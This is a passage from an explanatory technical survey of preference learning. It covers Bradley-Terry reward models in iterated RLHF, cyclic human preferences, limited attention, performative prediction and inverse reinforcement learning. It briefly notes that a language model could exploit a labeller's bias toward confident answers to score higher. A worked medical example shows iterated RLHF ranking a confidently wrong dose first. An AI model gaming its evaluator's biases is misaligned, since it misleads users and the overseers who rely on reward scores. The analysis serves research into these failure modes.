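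Neither experiment tests what happens when the choice rule is wrong. Asghari and colleagues' simulated person draws each choice from a Bradley-Terry model, so the rule is correct. Wolf and colleagues' labeller gives every response a single score, so its choices can never form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The labeller also acts as the judge, so if it had learned a bias from its human training data, such as favouring confident answers, a language model that exploited the bias would have scored higher.

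### When no set of scores fits

People's comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose a language model gives three kinds of answer to a medical question. A, the best, explains the options carefully and tells the reader to check the dose with a pharmacist. B is less thorough but states the correct dose. C confidently states the wrong dose. The true reward falls by 1 from A to B and by 1 from B to C. Readers prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time (log-odds of 1). They prefer B to C equally often, because B's dose helps them notice C's mistake. Nothing in A helps them notice it, so C's confidence persuades them, and they prefer A to C only 38 per cent of the time (log-odds of −0.5).

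No three scores reproduce these numbers, because the first two comparisons imply that A should score 2 more than C, while the third implies that C should score 0.5 more than A. More generally, Xing (2026) states in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that Bradley-Terry scores fit exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Here they add up to 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 around the loop from A to B to C and back to A.

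Developers can still fit the scores, and the result is a compromise. Let x be the fitted gap between A and B, and y the gap between B and C. If A–C pairs are w times as common as each of the other two kinds, a least-squares fit minimises

(x − 1)² + (y − 1)² + w(x + y + 0.5)².

The problem treats x and y alike, so they are equal at the minimum. Setting the derivative to zero gives x − 1 + w(2x + 0.5) = 0, and the fitted gap between A and C is

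2x = (2 − w)/(1 + 2w).

With equal weights, the gap is 1/3 and the scores rank A first, then B, then C. At w = 2, the three scores are equal. Above 2, the ranking reverses and the answer with the wrong dose comes first. With maximum likelihood, the method developers use, the ranking reverses once w passes 1.89. These changes result only from how often each pair comes up, since people's opinions about each pair stay the same.

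Pukdee and colleagues prove that this dependence holds in general. With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training converges to White's pseudo-true parameter, and the fit weights each pair by how often people compare it. Xing proves that when all the log-odds are small, the result is approximately a weighted least-squares fit like the one above.

More data only brings the estimate closer to that compromise. Pukdee and colleagues simulated one group of people who follow a Bradley-Terry model and another group who don't, with the same best-fitting scores for both. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the estimated scores fell from about 0.25 to 0.10 or less for both groups. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 7 to 3 percentage points for the first group, but only from 10 to 7 for the second.

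### Attention and bias

Xing traces such loops to limited attention. In this model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the true difference in reward times the reader's attention, which varies from pair to pair, plus a default bias. A split close to 50–50 can then mean that the two responses are about equally good or that one has a serious flaw few readers notice. In the Bradley-Terry model, both cases imply a small difference in reward.

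The fitted ranking can be wrong even if a majority prefers the better response in every pair. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best response and C the worst. C's flaws are obvious only beside B, so with one choice of scale, people prefer B to C 88 per cent of the time but A to C only 60 per cent. They also prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time. If the three pairs are weighted equally, the fitted model ranks B first, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

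Low attention also makes each comparison less informative. Suppose one response has a reward 1 higher than another, and a researcher wants to identify the better one with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. Under Xing's bound, this takes at least 4 comparisons if attention is 1 and there is no default bias, but at least 325 if attention is 0.1. If the researcher doesn't know how much attention readers paid and can't rule out a default bias, no number of comparisons is enough, because any set of rewards can fit the data under some combination of attention and bias.

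A bias toward confident answers produces no loops if readers overrate those answers by the same amount whatever the alternative. Each response's score is then its true reward (times a constant level of attention) plus a bonus for confidence. The Bradley-Terry model fits these choices perfectly, so every weighting of the pairs gives the same scores, and every round returns the same bias. This resembles the two-period example with a free cost, where every value of K gave the same wrong answer.

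Xing measured loops in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Loops accounted for 4.2 per cent of the weighted variation in the log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average and exceed 3.5 per cent only one time in twenty. The excess over noise is real but small. The medical example is extreme by comparison, with loops accounting for 93 per cent of the variation.

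The Arena figure describes averages over many prompts, and loops in individual prompts could be larger or could cancel out. Xing acknowledges that mixing different voters and prompts can also create loops, even when no voter's attention lapses.

### Which way a new round moves the scores

In iterated RLHF, the language model determines the weights. Suppose it writes both responses in each pair independently, and produces response j with probability π_j. Pairs of i and j then occur in proportion to π_i π_j. Write ℓ_ij for the log-odds of preferring i to j. The least-squares conditions reduce to

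r(i) = Σ_j π_j ℓ_ij,

up to a constant. Each response's score is its average log-odds against whatever the language model currently writes. A response that does well only against B loses its advantage once the language model stops writing B.

For three responses, the fitted gap between A and B is ℓ_AB minus the loop total times π_C. In Xing's example, with the percentages above, the gap is 0.4 − 2π_C. In the first round, C makes up a third of the responses, so the gap is negative and B ranks above A. C also gets a low score, so the retrained model writes it less often. If the new probabilities are proportional to exp(r), C's share falls to 13 per cent, the gap becomes 0.14, and the second round correctly ranks A first.

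The opposite happens in the medical example. The gap between A and C is 2.5π_B − 0.5, so A stays ahead of C only while the language model writes B more than 20 per cent of the time. Training against the first reward model makes B less common. If the training is strong enough, the next rounds mostly compare A with C, the only pair where readers miss the mistake.

New comparisons therefore corrected the ranking in one example and can reverse it in the other. Both examples use the same fitting method and unlimited data. Developers who don't know which comparisons people get wrong can't tell which case they are in. If people followed the Bradley-Terry rule, the loop total would be zero and the weights would not matter.

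### Self-consistent and still wrong

After enough rounds, the reward model may stop changing. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of such stopping points for any predictive model whose use affects the data it later learns from. They call a model performatively stable if refitting it to the data its use produces returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest prediction error of all models when each is judged on the data its own use produces.

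"Performative Prediction" illustrates the difference with a biased coin. With one choice of numbers, a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and its prediction influences the coin, which lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. Retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from 0, θ moves to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at 0.25. The model then gives heads a 75 per cent chance, which is exactly right. But a θ of 1/3 gives a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because it makes the coin more predictable. Neither value of θ gives a prediction of 70 per cent, the coin's chance of heads when θ is zero.

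Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and curves upwards everywhere, and the data do not shift too much when the model changes. The limit on this shift is the minimum curvature of the loss divided by a bound on how fast its slope can change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails. In a simple example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 for ever.

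If the conditions hold, stable and optimal models lie within a distance proportional to the model's influence on the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that they can be far apart when that influence is strong. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a proof that the stable policy can be suboptimal in reinforcement learning too.

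Wolf and colleagues apply this theory to iterated RLHF. In each round, the language model trains against the reward model, people compare the new responses, and the reward model is retrained with those comparisons. A round would leave a stable reward model unchanged, so it would not be overoptimised. They warn that the rounds may not converge, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the best policy.

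The medical example shows both outcomes. Suppose the language model restarts each round from equal probabilities and maximises its average score, r, minus a penalty weight times its divergence from those probabilities. Its probabilities are then proportional to exp(r / penalty weight). With a weight of 1, the rounds settle with A making up 39 per cent of responses, B 31 per cent and C 30 per cent, and refitting no longer changes the reward model. It then puts A above B by only 0.25 and B above C by 0.02, when both gaps should be 1.

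With a penalty weight of 0.2, the training is much stronger and the rounds never converge. The table shows the results if developers use only the latest comparisons.

| Round | Share of A, B and C in the comparisons (per cent) | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 33 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 62, 27, 12 | A, C, B |
| 3 | 69, 2, 29 | C, A, B |
| 4 | 9, 2, 88 | B, C, A |
| 5 | 0, 98, 2 | A, B, C |
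| 6 | 99, 1, 0 | C, A, B |

From round 3 onwards, the top-ranked answer changes from C to B to A and back to C. Once an answer becomes common, the next round favours whichever answer people prefer to it. Developers would have the right ranking if they stopped after round 5, but would deploy the wrong dose if they stopped one round later.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds delays the error but doesn't prevent it. The fitted gap between A and C is 0.33 after the first round and 0.35 after the second. It then falls to 0.17, 0.01 and −0.08, so C overtakes A in the fifth round. Pooling was the best policy in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but there a single score produced all the labels and the only problem was unfamiliar responses. That result doesn't show that pooling works when the choice rule is wrong.

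### When people's answers change too

In the medical example, the rounds change which pairs people see but not how they choose within any pair. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that changing how common each case is does no harm if the model is flexible enough to predict each case separately. A more common case gets more weight in the fit, but the best prediction for it stays the same. A Bradley-Terry model can't predict each pair separately, because its three predictions in the example depend on only two gaps.

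Hardt then considers people whose behaviour responds to the predictions. A video site, for example, shows a video more prominently if it predicts a long watch time, and people watch it for longer as a result. Suppose the average watch time is s + fp, where s is the part that reflects the video's quality, p is the site's prediction and f is the strength of the feedback. Each retraining replaces p with s + fp. If f is between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at s/(1 − f).

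If f is the same for every video, this multiplies all the scores by the same factor and keeps the ranking, but the ranking can change if f varies. A video with a quality of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.2 ends up with a score of 1.25, while one with a quality of 0.8 and a feedback strength of 0.5 ends up with 1.6. The site's predictions are then accurate for both videos, but they rank the worse one higher.

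### How one developer refreshes its reward models

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta updated the language model behind the AI characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, going through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025. After each release, Meta sampled recent conversations and had trained annotators compare alternative responses for how engaging they were. It then fitted new Bradley-Terry reward models and used them to train the next version.

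Developers also control which comparisons enter the data. Meta capped each character at 3 per cent of the sampled conversations and required at least 10 per cent of the samples to be opening turns. It also filtered out pairs based on differences in length and emoji count, to keep the reward model from relying on such superficial features. If the choice rule is wrong, each of these decisions can change the fitted scores as well as their precision.

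Nie and colleagues fitted a second kind of reward model that takes both responses as input and directly predicts which one people prefer. It doesn't have to assign each response a fixed score, so it can represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They used this model only to evaluate new versions. For reinforcement learning, they still used the model that scores each response separately.

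The company tested each public release on randomly selected users for seven days. Seven of the eight releases increased engagement, and the largest increases were 8.8 per cent in breadth of engagement and 19.4 per cent in depth. Unlike Wolf and colleagues' simulated judge, these tests check the outcome with real users, but they measure how much people use the product, not how much it benefits them.

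## What can correct a wrong choice model?

Refitting the same choices does not correct a wrong choice model, and collecting new comparisons can make the learned scores better or worse. Correcting the model requires information about people that the recorded choices don't contain, or an assumption in place of that information.

### Testing the fit

The easiest check is to compare the model's fitted choice probabilities with the observed ones. In the two-period example, the observer wrongly assumed that a person with a discount factor of 0.5 did not discount. The fitted model predicted that 52.1 per cent of people go on and 66.1 per cent pick A, but the true figures were 41.5 and 73.1 per cent. A likelihood-ratio test combines such gaps into one statistic and rejects the model if it exceeds 3.84, which happens only 5 per cent of the time when the model is right. With 200 decisions from each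 period, the test would reject this model about 95 per cent of the time.

Small errors are harder to detect. When 1 percentage point more people went on than the model predicted, a sample of 10,000 people gave a bias of 1.5 standard errors. The same test would detect that error in only 28 per cent of such samples, because fitting θ absorbs part of the error before the comparison. If a change in θ can reproduce the whole error, the test can't detect it at any sample size.

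The test also needs more choice probabilities than parameters. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, take any choice probabilities P that are all above zero, and any function v of the state. They prove that exactly one reward function produces those choices under the softmax rule and has v as its value function:

r(s,a) = log P(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′).

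With ten states and three actions, the observer sees 20 independent probabilities and has 30 rewards to fit to them, so the fit is always perfect and the comparison can never reveal a mistake. The test can detect a mistake only if the observer restricts the reward. If the model then fails the test, the observer can't tell whether the restriction or the choice rule is false.

Some restrictions are mild. For example, if a task ends at a known date with a known final reward, the observer might assume only that the other rewards stay the same as that date approaches. A single reward function then has to fit the decisions at every date, and for many records of decisions no such function exists. Cao and colleagues show that if a reward function does fit, it is unique up to a constant, provided that the person can reach every state by a common date and that different plans spend sufficiently different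 amounts of time in each state.

The loops described earlier can be used to test the model on pairwise comparisons. Xing ran this test on Chatbot Arena votes covering 74 pairs of language models. There were 31 free differences between scores, which left 43 independent loops to check. The test rejected the Bradley-Terry model with a p-value of 0.008. The misfit was about 0.0013 bits per comparison after allowing for noise, and it seemed largest for coding prompts.

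### Hidden types and hidden attention

If the model is wrong because the population is mixed, the observer can add hidden types to it and learn about them from repeated choices by the same person. Suppose half of a population picks the café 80 per cent of the time and the other half picks it 20 per cent of the time. With one lunch per person, the observer sees an even split, as if everyone were indifferent. With two lunches per person, 68 per cent of people make the same choice twice, compared with 50 per cent if everyone were indifferent. A model with two types has three unknowns (one type's share of the population and each type's probability of picking the café), and three lunches per person are enough to recover them.

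Chen and colleagues build on Arcidiacono and Miller's 2011 method, which alternates between two steps. It first calculates from each person's history how likely they are to belong to each type. Someone who chose the café twice has a 94 per cent probability of belonging to the café-loving half. It then refits each type's reward, weighting people by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. The improvement over a single-type model comes from the added types, not from the number of repetitions.

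That improvement can be large. In Chen and colleagues' study of household demand for cola, a model without hidden types understated price sensitivity by up to about 85 per cent and the compensation households would need for a soda tax by up to about 90 per cent.

Hidden types are easy to confuse with habits. Someone who buys cola every week may simply like it, or last week's purchase may have made them want more. Chen and colleagues point out that a temporary policy has lasting effects only in the second case. Each type also follows the softmax rule, so a temptation that everyone shares still appears in the estimates as a preference.

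Repeated choices do not help with inattention that varies from one comparison to another. In Xing's model, a reward difference of 2 at an attention of 0.2 gives the same choices as a difference of 0.4 at full attention. Telling the two apart requires measuring attention. Xing gives the example of a perceptual task, where people's response times and gaze can add to the information from their choices. Xing also suggests experiments that vary how much time, information and AI assistance evaluators get.

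### Can behaviour alone separate wants from mistakes?

A more ambitious remedy is to assume no particular bias and learn the whole choice rule from data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this cannot work without further assumptions. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases.

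Their first result is that behaviour alone rules out no reward function. The proof takes one line. For any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward, so that planner fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with any reward function. Alice's detour to the donut shop fits a person who prefers the café and gives in to temptation. It also fits someone who wants nothing and walks by rote, someone who wants to take exactly the steps she takes, and someone who hates every step and always does the opposite of what she wants.

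The last three explanations sound contrived, but preferring simple explanations does not exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Given the shortest program for any pair that fits, a few more lines can apply its planner to its reward to obtain the behaviour, then output a planner that always produces that behaviour and a reward of zero. The walking-by-rote explanation is therefore never much more complex than the simplest one. The same construction works for the other two.

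We can also reverse the sign of every reward in the true explanation and use a planner that reverses it back before planning. The behaviour is unchanged and the program is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The size of this slight difference in length depends on the programming language, and one could devise a language in which the true pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but this is a judgement rather than a proven result. They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the contrived ones, because it must specify many details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their argument for this conjecture is only qualitative, but the mirror-image problem does not depend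 on it.

The argument already assumes perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour, so more data does not weaken it. Watching the person in more environments may not help either, because an arbitrary planner can behave differently in each. Yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. A machine would also need such assumptions to judge what a person wants.

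### Learning biases with some help

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept this argument and ask which added assumptions would be enough. They assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They also assume either that the observer already knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

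If the observer knows the rewards in some tasks, it fits a neural network to predict behaviour from a reward function and a map of the environment. It then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that explain behaviour in the other tasks. If the observer knows no rewards, it first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Because the network starts close to optimal planning, it is hard for the fitting to reach the mirror-image explanation.

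Shah and colleagues tested both methods on 14-by-14 grids with 8,000 demonstrations from each of twelve simulated people. One person was optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident, and one underconfident. Two were prone to temptation, but only one of them foresaw it. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows the true reward a machine earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows how often each fitted model predicted the optimal person's actions after the walls moved.

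| Method | Reward, average of twelve people | Reward, optimal person | Actions predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| network trained to assume optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| network trained to assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| learned biases, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| learned biases, near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| learned biases, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
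| exact planner, assumed optimal | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

Learning the biases did better on average than assuming a fixed rule. Without the near-optimal start, the learned rewards were almost worthless, although this version predicted the person's actions best. The exact planner predicted actions worst but recovered the optimal person's reward almost perfectly. Several actions are often equally good, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Without the near-optimal start, alternating between fitting the network and fitting the rewards was no better than adjusting both together, with an average of −3.9 per cent, so repetition did not make up for the missing assumption.

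Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate network. Their figures, all from simulated people, support this for people who make no random errors. With these people, the exact planner earned between 87 and 99 per cent of the maximum, even when they had biases it ignored. It earned only 9 per cent with a person who was optimal apart from random errors, which is why its overall average is below that of the learned methods. The networks date from 2019, and better ones should help. The assumptions are harder to improve, because people may use different rules of thumb in different kinds of task, and someone still has to supply the known rewards or decide that the person is close to optimal.

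### Watching the same person in another environment

If the observer is willing to keep the softmax rule, a second environment can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. A single environment leaves v free because each choice reflects an immediate reward and the value of what follows, and the record shows only their combined effect. Suppose the same person, with the same reward function, also acts in an environment with transition probabilities p̃ and discount factor β̃. Writing the reward formula once for each environment and subtracting gives

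log P(a|s) − log P̃(a|s) = β Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a)v(s′) − v(s) − β̃ Σ_s′ p̃(s′|s,a)ṽ(s′) + ṽ(s).

The left-hand side is known. Each state-action pair gives one equation, and each state has two unknowns, v and ṽ. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if setting the left-hand side to zero everywhere forces v or ṽ to be constant across states. Under that condition, either exactly one reward function (up to a constant) explains both sets of choices, or none does.

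The second possibility lets us test the choice model. With ten states and three actions, two environments give 40 independent choice probabilities, while the reward has 29 differences to estimate. That leaves 11 restrictions that a wrong choice rule could violate.

Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are nearly degenerate, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a negative result for variables that people's actions do not affect, such as the weather. If Alice enjoys sunshine equally whatever she does, sunshine raises the value of all her options by the same amount, so her enjoyment never shows in her choices. There may also be no suitable second environment. Rawat and Rust note that Denmark's tax on new cars had varied too little for past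 data to show how people would respond to a lower tax.

The theorem also takes both discount factors as known and constant. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that earlier identification results, including this one, all assume exponential discounting.

### A second cost in the two-period example

Can a second environment also reveal the discount factor? Suppose people have a discount factor of 0.5, the true θ is 1 and the cost of going on is 1. The observer knows only that 41.5 per cent of people go on and that 73.1 per cent of those then pick A. Two false explanations that assume no discounting fit these figures exactly. One sets the cost to 1.657, while the other uses the correct cost but sets the values of A and B to 0.343 and −0.657.

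Now the observer adds a fee that is worth exactly 1 unit of reward to the person. The table compares this change with two others.

| Change | True share going on (per cent) | Predicted with a cost of 1.657 | Predicted with lower rewards for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| cost rises by 1 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| half of those who go on get nothing | 33.8 | 26.9 | 33.8 |
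| A's reward rises by 1 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 61.5 |

The second cost does not separate the discount factor β from the reward. The log-odds of continuing are βV minus the cost, where V is the value of period 2, so a fee of 1 lowers them by 1 whatever β is. The experiment does test whether people respond to the fee as the softmax predicts, but fees of other sizes would give no more information about β.

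An observer who could replace the unknown cost with a known total of 2 would learn more. Since 20.7 per cent go on, the log-odds are −1.343, so βV must be 0.657. If B's reward is 0, V is 1.313 and β is 0.5. But an observer who doesn't know B's reward can't rule out a β of 1 with B's reward at −0.657.

Raising A's reward lets the observer find the discount factor because it changes only the future. The observer can see from the period 2 choices that the log-odds of A rise from 1 to 2, which raises V by 0.814. The log-odds of going on rise by 0.407, and dividing 0.407 by 0.814 gives the discount factor, 0.5. Neither the cost nor B's reward affects this calculation, as long as both stay the same.

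The calculation still relies on the softmax rule in period 2. The person in the earlier temptation example did not discount, but chose as though B were worth 0.5 more than it was. For this person, the calculation gives a discount factor of 1.13. The observer could tell from a value above 1 that something else is wrong. If the same person had a discount factor of 0.8, the calculation would give 0.91, which is wrong but looks plausible.

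### A sequence of tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the machine design its own experiments. The person has a fixed reward between −1 and 1 for each state, and each task adds a known reward to it. The person starts in some state and can stay or move to a reference state worth 0. An optimal person stays if the sum of the fixed and added rewards is positive. Each task halves the range of possible values for a state's fixed reward, and the machine can do this for every state at once, so seven tasks are enough to find all the rewards to within 0.01. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a similar result for a machine that changes only the environment.

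This design avoids the discounting problem because staying gives the same reward in every period and leaving gives nothing, so the better option is the same under any discount factor and under hyperbolic discounting. It does not protect against other mistakes. If temptation makes someone stay whenever the sum is above −0.5, the search settles on a reward that is 0.5 too high. A single random slip can also permanently exclude the true reward.

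The machine usually can't choose its tasks so freely. Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in an arbitrary order, with the person demonstrating the right behaviour each time the machine's plan falls short by more than ε. They show that the number of such corrections is at most a multiple of d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown rewards. This bound does not guarantee that the machine learns the reward, because if the same task keeps recurring, the machine can copy the first demonstration for ever and learn nothing more. In a fixed environment where the machine can choose only the added rewards, it can identify the person's reward if the available plans differ enough in how much time they spend in each state. The bound on its error is inversely proportional to a measure of that variation.

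### Reporting a range

When no experiment is possible, the observer can report every answer consistent with the data. In the two-period example, suppose the observer wants to predict what percentage of people will go on after A's reward rises by 1. The observer knows that B is worth nothing, but doesn't know the cost or the discount factor. Any discount factor from 0 to 1 fits the original choices, and the predictions range from 41.5 to 61.5 per cent. If the observer assumes that the cost lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the predictions range from 48.5 to 54.7 per cent, which still includes the true figure of 51.6.

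*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for models of realistic size. Once the researcher fixes the rewards of one reference action, the choice probabilities determine the rewards of all other actions. A computer can therefore search over the reference rewards to find the smallest and largest values of the outcome of interest, subject to restrictions the researcher finds credible, such as positive costs. A separate procedure based on repeated subsampling accounts for sampling noise.

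Kalouptsidi and colleagues applied this approach to a study of export subsidies by Das, Roberts and Tybout, which found that subsidies to export revenue gave the highest net returns and subsidies to the cost of entering foreign markets gave the lowest. That study had assumed, among other things, that firms recover nothing when they stop exporting. Kalouptsidi and colleagues confirmed the ranking under weaker assumptions, but only if the amount recovered was the same in all circumstances. Without that restriction, entry subsidies could give the highest net returns.

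A range of predictions can also allow for a wrong distribution of the shocks. Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, calculate the lowest and highest predictions as this distribution varies within a chosen statistical distance of the assumed one, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The distribution matters most for rare actions. If 2 per cent of people choose an option and its reward rises by 2, the softmax predicts that 13 per cent will choose it, while normally distributed shocks with the same variance give 17 per cent. For a broad class of models, searching over all the allowed distributions reduces to a convex optimisation problem with few variables. As the allowed distance grows, the range usually approaches the one the researcher would get with no assumption about the distribution.

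Christensen and Connault also question whether it suits this problem to assume, as Bugni and Ura's theorem does, that the model's errors shrink as the sample grows. That assumption fits errors that more data would help to detect, but choices may never reveal the distribution of the shocks. Christensen and Connault's method still assumes that the model is exactly right for some distribution and some parameters, so it does not protect against temptation or false beliefs.

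A range is enough to judge how far to trust a prediction, but a machine that acts for someone has to choose a single plan. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to this problem. If every reward function remains possible, the worst-case loss of any plan, meaning the most it could lose under any reward function, is at least half that of the worst plan. To improve on this bound, the machine needs restrictions that exclude some reward functions.
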